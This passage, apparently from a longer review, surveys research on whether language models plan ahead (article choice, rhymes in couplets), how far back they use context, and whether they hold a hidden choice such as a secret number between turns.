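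They then replaced all the activations at that last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the models relied on the information the probe read there, they should have written the other animal. Every model did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change.

This doesn't prove that the models chose the animal late. The patch affected only one token, and the models may have held the same information at several. They also still had access to the original first sentence. If stories about ponds usually feature frogs, a probe can predict the frog by detecting the pond. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that several features might have to change together. They still doubt that the models were planning, because the words before the animal would suit almost any animal, as in one model's "a small, curious fox".

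Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on 1,000 passages of general text to predict the tokens that three models would write next. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. The models always chose the most likely token, so the later text was in principle predictable from the earlier text. The result therefore concerns what a simple probe can read from the activations at a single token, and a more flexible probe or more training data might do better. It still suggests that models don't routinely encode the token eight positions ahead in a form that a simple probe can read.

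### "An accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires more than successful probing. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word at least two tokens later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning.

A test for planning should check whether a model's representation of a later word affects both that word and the words leading up to it. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation didn't affect the word leading up to "Austin".

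"An accountant" can meet both conditions. The prompt gives one completed example, about a biologist, and ends with "Someone who handles financial records is". The planned word is "accountant", and the earlier word that depends on it is "an".

Hanna and Ameisen traced the computation with transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce part of what each layer computes using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to a single concept. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. These features activated others that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

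They checked this account by changing the features. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned noun to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Boosting the same number of randomly chosen features did not help. Neither change had much effect for nouns that take "a", probably because the models write "a" by default and need to represent the noun in advance only when the article should be "an".

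A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature could promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which blocks any effect that passes through intermediate features. The planning features then had much weaker effects, and boosting them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. In a separate test, steering with the planning features often made the models write the planned noun but seldom made them write an article. Most of the effect on "an" therefore seems to come from a further step in which the model matches an article to the noun.

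Boosting also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, whose outputs often fail the article test. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, seldom had any active planning features. The results for "is" and "are" were similar, and the clearest features were those for the number 1. In the Spanish task, planning features were scarce and changing them had little effect.

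### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can prepare a couplet's rhyme over most of a line, whereas an article comes only one word before its noun. Nainani and colleagues took their "grab it" couplet from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

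When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku dropped the comparison and wrote a line ending in "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green", one token at a time. This changed the rhyme only when they did it at the newline. In 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

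The published examples show why the definition's second condition is necessary. After a line about moonlight, the injection produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the earlier words lead naturally to the last one. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green". The injected feature determined the last word of that line, but the earlier words hardly lead to it.

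Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their transcoder missed some features or the model does not always plan. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the case studies they present are among these successes. The poems are good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not good evidence of how often it does. Outside researchers cannot repeat the work because they have no access to Haiku's activations.

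### Rhymes in open models

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines on 43 topics, and found a different process. The larger models began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active, and the models retrieved the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers switched these features on early, the models rhymed more than two words too early, sometimes repeatedly, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

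They then tested the two conditions separately. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning under the researchers' definition. For comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model was about 60% accurate on ordinary couplets.

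To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and had each model supply it again, still steering towards the new rhyme. They did this with both the line written under steering and the original line. If the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the models should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original. They produced it about equally often after either line.

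There were some exceptions over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for a specific word, such as "night", just before it began the phrase "in the night". Injecting such features into stories sometimes made models write a whole phrase leading to the word, and larger models did this more often.

*What's the plan?* reached a more positive conclusion in January 2026, describing implicit planning as universal and present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. It tested 23 open models on ten rhyme sounds. To change a rhyme from sound A to sound B, the researchers added this vector to the activations at one token:

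v = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in B − average activations for lines ending in A)

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. For most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering.

To test whether the second line prepared for its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to fill in the gap. If a model completes "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick" or another word with that ending, the words of the second line must have prompted that choice, because there is no first line to rhyme with. All 23 models chose the right rhyme sound more often than chance. When the models had written the line under steering, they favoured the new sound to a similar degree in filling the gap.

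A month after Hanna and Ameisen's paper, Ma and Rui asked where in the text the models hold the rhyme. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the newline, and within each of three families the signal was strongest in the largest model. They then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, for example replacing those for "fright" with those for "fear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one token.

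| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the newline. None of the others exceeded 7% there. Probes had also found the rhyme at the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but changing it had almost no effect. These models may copy information about the rhyme word to the newline without reading it back.

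In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline began to work. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. Patching only the information these five heads carried from the last word to the newline changed 57% of the rhymes, compared with 63% when they replaced all the newline's activations at the most effective layer. Patching random sets of heads changed none.

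These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A steering experiment with ten rhyme sounds gave the same pattern for the largest model in each family, so the difference between models is better supported than the exact rates.

### Which of these results conflict

Definitions account for most of the difference between finding planning "from 1 billion parameters" and finding it in only one of 14 models. *What's the plan?* counts an effect at the last word of the first line as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui look for an effect at the newline. Where the two studies tested the same models at the newline, they largely agree. *What's the plan?* found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, and Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B.

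An effect at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning, because a model that improvises also has to use the first line when it needs a rhyme. If the experimenter has made "fright" look like "fear", the model will retrieve the wrong sound. An effect at the newline is stronger evidence because the newline isn't a word to be rhymed, but a model could still store the rhyme sound there and use it only at the end of the second line. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their result for Gemma-3-27B doesn't establish backward planning.

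The gap-filling test in *What's the plan?* does address backward planning, and its result is in tension with Hanna and Ameisen's, since both studies include Qwen-3 models. The tests differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, so a model could often find the new rhyme whether or not the second line had prepared for it. *What's the plan?* removed the first line, which would reveal much weaker preparation. It also set a lower standard, since it required only that the rate be above chance, not that the preparation be strong.

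However, gap-filling may also reflect the poem's subject. "Night", "light" and "bright" rhyme, but they are also related in meaning. A first line about night makes a second line about light more likely, and "light" may then fit as the last word of that line without any planning. Steering with an average of such lines could change the subject as well as the sound. Ma and Rui's prompts suggest a control, because they pair words that are close in meaning but differ in sound, such as "grief" with "pain" and "bliss" with "joy". If gap-filling still favoured the right rhyme sound with these pairs, the subject could not easily explain the result.

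The two studies' results for articles also seem to conflict. In *What's the plan?*, steering towards a different noun changed the balance of "a" and "an" in all 23 models, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's test always wrote "a". *What's the plan?* measured how often each article appeared in answers to questions, whereas Hanna and Ameisen scored the single article that a model predicted after a description. A model whose use of "an" rises from 5% to 20% would show an effect in the first study but fail the second.

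The models still differ in whether they use the newline. Haiku and Gemma-3-27B do, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B do not. Size alone can't explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui do not settle on a cause.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. The training text always supplies the correct previous word, so a model that would have written the wrong article ("a" or "an") never has to continue from its mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output could increase the pressure, so these results may not hold for models trained that way.

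### How far ahead the activations reach

Other studies estimate how far ahead a model's activations carry information, whether or not that information affects the present choice. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for chains of thought. Its probe, Tele-Lens, takes the activations at each token of the reasoning and predicts the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. The researchers used it on 12 tasks with Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning.

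In one task, Parity, the models must say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. They count through the sequence in writing. The table shows the probability that the probe assigned to the correct answer, where guessing would give 0.50.

| Point in the count | Trained 7B model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
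| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |

With one digit left to count, the probe could not yet predict the answer, even though that digit was already in the prompt. But parity is close to a worst case for detecting an answer before the count ends. The models performed near chance when they had to answer without writing any reasoning, so they could hardly have computed the answer in advance, and doing so was unnecessary because the count would produce it.

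On general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning, but it was less accurate than the model answering without reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned argument.

The trained model's five most likely predictions for the wording of the reasoning included the correct token more than half the time, up to two tokens ahead. Beyond that, accuracy fell on most tasks, but it held up better on tasks such as Parity, whose reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The probe also predicted the length of the reasoning well for Parity, but it only had to detect the length of the question, because a longer sequence takes longer to count. Its predictions were poor on a task about connections in a graph, where this shortcut doesn't work.

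Ustaomeroglu and colleagues avoided training a probe for each target. For two sets of compressed activations, A and B, they estimated the mutual information

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × ln [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes. If A and B each take two equally likely values and always match, I is ln 2, or about 0.69. If they are unrelated, it is zero. Here A summarised all the model's activations over the prompt, except those in the last layer, and B summarised the last-layer activations from which it chose a later token.

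The researchers trained small models, built like the smallest GPT-3, on each task. On the synthetic grammar task, the mutual information was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In the path-finding task, where a model reads a shuffled list of links and writes a route from a start to a goal, the mutual information stayed high along the route. On the shorter routes, the activations over the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate stop than with the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but they also note that the links leave less uncertainty about the later stop.

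Each puzzle had two correct routes and one false one. When the models solved a puzzle, their early activations shared six to eight times as much information with the correct route they didn't take as with the false route. On longer puzzles this ratio fell to between 1.4 and 1.9. The models therefore seem to retain some information about alternative routes, and this is clearer on easier puzzles.

The ten tokens reported for the grammar and the two reported for Tele-Lens are not comparable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided each set of values by its own maximum, so their curves show how quickly information declines within a task but not how much there is. Tele-Lens must predict the exact token, while mutual information also captures much vaguer relationships. Neither study changed the activations to test whether later output would change too.

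An early computation that causally affects later output could be pre-caching, which is done for later tokens, or one of the "breadcrumbs" that the 2024 study distinguished from it, which help the present prediction and are also useful later. The "accountant" feature helps the model choose "an", so it could be a breadcrumb, although it satisfies Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. A rhyme stored at the newline is a better candidate for pre-caching if it doesn't affect the first word of the next line. An experimenter could test this by removing the stored rhyme and checking whether that word changes.

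### When outputs and activations disagree

For articles, the evidence from outputs and activations agrees. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model usually writes the correct article, and changing its representation of the noun changes the article. We can conclude that it plans one word past the article in this task. The same model's couplets show that we can't extend this conclusion to a whole line of verse.

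The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters did badly on "an" until the researchers boosted their planning features, which suggests that default behaviour understates what they can do. But multiplying a feature by five may produce a state that the model never reaches by itself, so the result justifies trying better prompts or further training but doesn't prove that either would work. Suppressing a feature that is already active, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit", gives better evidence about what a model ordinarily does.

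A failure to find a plan inside the model shouldn't overturn a well-controlled result from its outputs. A dispatcher that passes the closed-street test and its controls has taken the later stop into account, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it. But an experimenter who can't find the plan doesn't know the mechanism, and so has no basis for predicting whether the model will plan equally far ahead on another kind of task.

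A probe can also be useful without a causal test if the claim is modest. Xu and colleagues made Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever their probe was confident about the answer within the first five tokens. At the strictest threshold, the model skipped 16.2% of questions on a test of common sense and none on Parity, and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. The probe can evidently identify questions that don't need written reasoning, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads to decide its answer.

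Testing the four-in-a-row models requires both kinds of measurement. An experimenter could train a probe to predict the final move from the activations just before the model starts comparing candidates. If the probe failed, the move might still be there in a form the probe could not read. If it succeeded, the experimenter could patch in activations from a board where the model chose a different move, leaving the written text unchanged, and delete the chosen branch as before. If the model then switched to the other move, that would be good evidence that it had chosen before writing out the comparison. If it produced the original move again, it probably either worked the move out again from the board or had kept another copy that the patch missed.

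## Shortening, shuffling and replacing earlier text

Memory span is in one respect easier to measure than the planning horizon, because the past is already written out in the context window. An experimenter can cut, shuffle or replace an earlier passage and check whether the model's predictions change. (If an agent also keeps notes outside the context, these edits leave the notes intact.)

The experimenter takes an existing passage, gives the model the text before it, and records the probability the model assigns to each token in the passage. The model doesn't have to write anything, and this target passage stays the same throughout.

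### What each change isolates

Suppose a novel introduces a ship's cook called Barnaby. A few thousand words later someone opens the galley door, and the next word is "Barnaby". A model that sees all the earlier text gives this word a probability of 0.30. If the experimenter cuts everything except the last few pages, the probability falls to 0.10. If the experimenter keeps the distant pages but shuffles their words, the probability is 0.15.

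The loss caused by a change f is

loss(f) = ln p(x | h, r) − ln p(x | f(h), r)

where x is the target, h is the distant text and r is the recent text, which stays intact. Cutting costs ln(0.30/0.10), or 1.10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Shuffling costs ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69 nats. The first figure is the whole benefit of the distant pages. The second is the benefit of their word order, since the shuffled pages still contain every word. The remaining 0.41 nats is what the words contribute in any order, perhaps because the name Barnaby is among them.

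Cutting also shortens the input, which can itself affect a model. Replacing the distant pages with an equally long passage from another novel avoids this. If replacing the pages worsens the model's predictions more than cutting them does, the unrelated passage is probably misleading the model.

A result on one word is weak evidence, so experimenters average the loss over thousands of target tokens. They repeat the test with the altered text starting farther and farther back. They often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A rise of 0.04 nats in the average loss raises perplexity by about 4%.

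### About 200 tokens

*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (Khandelwal, He and colleagues, 2018) ran these tests on a recurrent network, a common design for language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and keeps a summary of fixed size, so it can't go back to the original text. Once the network had about the last 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 of Wikipedia, adding all the earlier text improved perplexity by only about 1%.

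Within that range, shuffling a 20-token stretch mattered much less once the stretch lay more than 20 tokens back, and shuffling or reversing everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing the same distant text with a random passage did raise the loss, so the network still used the words but not their order. Khandelwal and colleagues concluded that it retained distant text only as a rough topic.

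The network used 200 tokens of context on average, but the amount varied widely with the target word. It relied on the last 10 tokens to predict words such as "the". Text more than 50 tokens back did not improve its predictions of common words in general, but the network needed more than 200 tokens to predict rarer ones.

### Surprise or forgetting

If a network's predictions get worse after a page of shuffled words, it may have lost information that it was using. But a network trained on ordinary prose has had no training on shuffled text, so the shuffling may also have disrupted its computation. Errors caused by that disruption don't measure what the network remembers.

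Khandelwal and colleagues describe their losses as upper bounds because they didn't train their network on altered text, and unfamiliar input can itself raise the loss. This bias matters less for null results, since it can't easily explain why shuffling the distant words changed nothing.

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, removed the surprise by training a separate transformer for each kind of alteration. All the models had the design of GPT-2 and learned from about 100 million words of Wikipedia. One never saw the distant text, one saw 512 extra tokens of it intact, and the others saw those 512 tokens only after shuffling or deletion. Each model was therefore used to the kind of text it met in the test. The share of usable information that an alteration removes is

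A = (L_altered − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact)

where L is a model's average loss. The denominator is the usable information in the distant text, meaning the improvement that a model of this kind can actually get from it. O'Connor and Andreas give the example of a hashed password, a scrambled version that almost determines the password but from which no practical program can recover it. Its usable information is zero. If the three probabilities for "Barnaby" came from models trained in this way, A for shuffling would be 0.69/1.10, or 63%.

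In the table, "mid-range" refers to predictions of the first 256 tokens after the altered passage and "long-range" to the next 256.

| Change to the distant text | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with still earlier text from the same source | 55% | 69% |

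Replacing the passage with earlier text from the same source removed most of the usable information, even though the topic stayed roughly the same. These transformers therefore used distant text for more than its topic. Local word order mattered much more than sentence order.

The 84% is a share of a small gain, however. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so shuffling raised the loss by roughly 0.03 nats per token. Some of the distant words even made predictions worse. Models given only the nouns kept most of the mid-range information and made slightly better long-range predictions than models given every word. Deleting words shortens the text, so O'Connor and Andreas added padding at the start to keep the length constant.

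Retraining measures what a model could learn to extract from shuffled text, but the experimenter may want to know what an existing model uses. A model trained on lists of nouns may rely on them in a way that an ordinary model doesn't. Outside researchers also can't retrain a commercial model for every alteration. They can instead replace the distant passage with fluent text from another document, which at least looks like training text. When they delete particular words, they can compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of words at random.

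### Beyond 2,000 tokens

By 2021, some transformers could take about 8,000 tokens as input. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested one of them, the 490-million-parameter Routing Transformer, on books published before 1919. Perplexity stopped improving once the context reached 2,000 tokens. Shuffling the text more than 2,000 tokens back, or replacing it with a passage from another book, made almost no difference overall.

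The model did use distant text in some cases, but the average loss did not show it. The model was better at predicting words that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back than words that had not appeared at all, and deleting those earlier appearances removed some of this benefit. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the previous heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", the loss on that token rose by more than 10. In a sample of 220,000 tokens, the size they used, one such case raises the average loss by less than 0.0001, which is too small to notice.

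Sun and colleagues also pasted an exact copy of the target passage into the earlier text as a positive control. A copy within the last 512 tokens made the passage very easy to predict, but a copy more than 2,000 tokens back didn't help. The model could pick up single words from far back but not a sequence, which is good evidence against the explanation that old books just don't require much memory.

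Newer models make more use of word order than the recurrent network did. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to measure how much more an intact context helps than the same words shuffled, on ten text collections from six language families. The advantage of intact order fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens, but was still positive near 1,000 tokens. Under this rule, a token 500 places back contributes a tenth as much as one 50 places back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute about equally in total.

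Barenholtz also ran the test on random sequences of tokens, which contain nothing to remember. The models' perplexity still fell as the random context grew longer, so an experiment that only varied the length would have wrongly indicated memory. The difference between intact and shuffled text was close to zero, as expected. This control can't rule out that shuffling ordinary text affects the models because it makes the text strange, since shuffling a random sequence doesn't make it any stranger. Barenholtz also shuffled the recent text along with the distant text, while Khandelwal and colleagues kept the recent text intact, so the two results aren't directly comparable. His measurements stop well short of the 2,000 tokens at which Sun and colleagues' model stopped benefiting from more context.

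### Chess without a board

A model may need distant history even when the present situation should be enough. In chess, the current position almost completely determines which moves are legal.

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on lists of moves written as pairs of squares, such as "e2e4". They gave a model the first 51 to 100 moves of a new game and the starting square of the next move, and checked whether it predicted a legal destination for that piece. One version could attend to the whole game, and another only to the latest 50 tokens, or about 25 moves counting both players.

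| Training games | Whole history | Latest 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 69.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 86.0% |

With 200,000 games, the published scores are 97.7% and 95.8%. But the restricted model's row in that part of the table is identical to the row for a different design, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

The restriction hurt performance because the model had to work out the position from the moves alone, and a rook that last moved 40 moves ago doesn't appear in the latest 25. If the prompt had included a diagram of the position, cutting the early moves might have done no harm. An experimenter who finds that old text matters therefore has to check whether the same information was available elsewhere.

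The restricted model could also still get information from the early moves indirectly. The 50-token limit applies to each layer separately, and information can travel one window per layer, as Sun and colleagues note of a similar design. Over 12 layers that is about 600 tokens, more than a whole game. The experiment therefore shows how much worse the model does without direct access to old moves, which is probably a smaller drop than deleting them would cause.

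### Competing text in long contexts

Recent models can use text much farther back than 2,000 tokens, at least in some tasks. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, and varied the problem's position, the text's length and the kind of filler separately. When the filler was other problems with worked solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 100% of the problems at the end of the longest text and 96% of those in the middle, about 32,000 tokens back.

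MiMo-v2-Flash, an earlier model from Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% in the middle under the same conditions. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. The distance and the length were the same with both kinds of filler, so neither can explain the drop. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers to problems in the middle matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% at the end, so the models often seem to have answered the wrong problem.

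The four newer models in the study did better with solved problems as filler, and three scored within 6 points of their end-position results at 64,000 tokens. With unanswered problems as filler, all four still did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. However, filling the prompt with unanswered questions may also make it unclear which one the model should answer. Each condition used only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little.

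According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning of a text and others the end, although researchers often describe models as "lost in the middle" of long texts. The bias also changes with the length of the text, and one study found that it hardly matters in practical document search.

Similar earlier text can stop a model from recalling an answer, even one close by. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of updates in which each key, such as "visual art", received one value after another, and then asked for the current values. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), accuracy fell towards zero as old values accumulated, dropping by about the same amount each time their number doubled, even though the current value came right before the question. Most wrong answers were old values. Telling a model to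 forget the old values of particular keys made the interference worse.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) compared 39 models on recalling the first and latest values in such a stream, and found a general bias towards the first. As the number of updates grew, recall of the first value declined smoothly, while recall of the latest collapsed abruptly.

A long memory span shows that old text affects behaviour, but the experimenter still has to check whether it should. Suppose a customer changes her delivery address a dozen times and the courier dispatcher sends the van to the third address. Changing that address would change where the van goes, so by definition the dispatcher's memory span reaches back at least that far, even though the old address should have had no influence. A useful negative control is to change a superseded value and check that the behaviour stays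 the same.

### The same task in a longer text

Long inputs can also reduce accuracy when nothing competes with the relevant passage. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) put the information needed to solve a short problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and filler in between. In a separate test, the models had to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

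They then masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the information and the question. The only remaining difference from the short version was the distance between the information and the question. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
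| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Programming | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Du and colleagues link the drop to training, in which some distances between tokens are much more common than others. If they are right, the drop is another effect of surprise, caused by unfamiliar positions instead of unfamiliar words. This is a strong reason to keep the length constant when altering earlier text. In another test, they put blank space first and the information right before the question. The models still lost up to 20%, so moving the relevant text closer doesn't fully prevent the drop. Both models are small and several generations old, and three larger commercial models generally lost less.

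The loss also comes partly from the model's default behaviour. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the mathematics problem first and then solve it in a new, short prompt. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Extra text in a prompt can change how much a model reasons before it answers. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and longer additions shortened it by 50%. Across 30 hard mathematics problems, each run 50 times, accuracy fell mainly on those that were of medium or high difficulty for the model without the extra text. A model that fails after a long prompt may therefore have remembered everything but stopped reasoning too early.

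Length doesn't explain every decline either. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), agents had to restore missing parts of software, and deeper tasks required more repairs that depended on each other. Deeper tasks also produced longer contexts, but most of that growth happened by a depth of four, and success kept falling beyond that. Success also fell with depth among runs with contexts of similar length. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better (correlation of +0.11). These are comparisons of existing runs, not an experiment, but they suggest that agents on long tasks struggle mainly with combining the repairs.

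The newer studies show that recent models can use word order and specific facts from much farther back than the models of 2018 and 2021 could. Distance also predicts less reliably what recent models will use, because a model can solve a problem that appeared 32,000 tokens earlier and still miss an update it has just read.

### Finding a planted fact

Developers often demonstrate long memory by hiding a sentence in a long document and asking the model for it. Success shows that the model can find the sentence when told what to look for. In ordinary work, the model has to recognize without such a prompt that something it read much earlier is relevant to its current task.

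Du and colleagues found that Llama could recite a problem perfectly and still fail to solve it. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a supplied text and apply it. When the text was longer than 32,000 tokens, GPT-5.1 solved 16.2% of the tasks, and the other models solved fewer. That is far below what models score on finding planted sentences, although length may not be the only cause, since longer texts also contain more to learn.

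An experimenter can test whether an AI system uses a planted fact by changing the fact and comparing the system's later choices, without asking about it. For example, one version of a long brief could say early on that the bridge on the courier's route is closed to vans, and another could say that a bridge elsewhere is closed to them. Many pages later, the AI dispatcher has to choose a vehicle. If it picks the bicycle equally often in both versions, the experimenter can ask it in a separate run which bridge is closed to vans. A correct answer would mean that the dispatcher could still retrieve the fact but didn't apply it.

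## Testing for a choice the model never wrote down

An experimenter cannot cut or shuffle a number that a model claims to have thought of but has not written down. The experimenter can still copy the conversation and continue each copy with different questions. If the model fixed a number before the first question, its answers in every copy should fit that number. Most tests of latent state persistence are variations on this idea.

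### Asking for the reveal twice

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described a simple version based on twenty questions. The user tells a chatbot to think of an object, asks it a series of yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. The user then regenerates that last reply. Shanahan and colleagues say the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, which should not happen if it had settled on one at the start. They report no counts, so this is a prediction rather than a measured result.

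A player can answer every question without choosing an object, since each answer only has to fit the earlier ones. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the test, compares this to the physicist John Archibald Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, in which nobody picks an object beforehand.

If the object changes, that is good evidence against a fixed choice. An unchanged object is weaker evidence for one, because it may be the only object that still fits the answers, or the model may strongly tend to pick it. The test therefore works best early in the game, while many objects still fit.

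A test is still needed because statelessness alone doesn't rule out a fixed choice. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) calls language models "fundamentally stateless", because each call to a model starts the computation again from the text. But a model that processes the same text again also computes the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. If it settled on seven while processing "I've thought of a number", it would settle on seven again the next time. The choice therefore can't vary between two conversations with identical text.

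### Why the "Yes" answers should sum to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a calculation. A user tells a model to think of an integer between 1 and 10 without saying it. After the model confirms that it has, the user asks, "Is the number you're thinking of i?" Each conversation contains only one such question.

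Let X be the hidden number. If the model chose X before the question and answers honestly, it says "Yes" exactly when X = i. The probability of "Yes" to question i is then P(X = i), and

Σᵢ P(Yes | i) = Σᵢ P(X = i) = 1

because X has to be one of the ten numbers. The identity holds whatever the player's favourites are. Someone who picks 7 in 60% of games, 3 in 30% and 8 in 10% will say "Yes" at those rates when asked about those numbers and never when asked about the others.

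Huang and colleagues tested 17 models, running each of the ten questions 200 times, for 2,000 conversations per model. The table gives the sum for some of these models.

| Model | Sum of "Yes" rates |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0.030 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.195 |

Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and two other versions of GPT-4o, never said "Yes". The paper reports a sum of −0.005 for o1-mini, which is impossible for a sum of frequencies. It may be a misprint for 0.005, which would mean one "Yes" in 2,000 conversations.

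Huang and colleagues conclude that the models do not commit to a number. They suggest that a model instead judges how likely the user's guess is to be right, and since any guess has only a one-in-ten chance, "No" is usually the safer answer.

### What the sum can and cannot show

A sum far from 1 is evidence that the model is not answering honestly about a fixed number. But a model that remembers nothing and says "Yes" to each question one time in ten also scores 1, so a sum of 1 is not evidence that the model is answering honestly about a fixed number.

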